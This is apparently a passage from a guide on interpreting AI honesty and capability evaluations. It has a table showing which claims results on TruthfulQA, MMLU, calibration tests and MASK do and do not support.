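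The table applies when each result compares the same model with and without the intervention, and the difference is too large to be noise.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | The model scores higher on TruthfulQA | It is more truthful or more honest |
| More true answers on free-form TruthfulQA, with no loss of informativeness | It repeats fewer common misconceptions | It makes fewer errors on other subjects |
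| Higher MMLU score | It does better on this exam | It is safer or more honest |
| Lower calibration error, with accuracy reported separately | Its confidence matches its accuracy better | It knows more |
| Fewer wrong answers on several free-form tests, with correct and declined answers also reported | It makes fewer factual errors | It says what it believes |
| Fewer lies on MASK, but more evasions | It lies less under pressure | It reports its beliefs more often |
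| Fewer lies and more explicitly honest answers on MASK, with unchanged beliefs | It reports its beliefs more often under this kind of pressure | It is honest in every setting |
| The same MASK result, with no loss of refusal or other safety properties | The method is safety progress on honesty, even if MMLU also rises | The model is safer overall |
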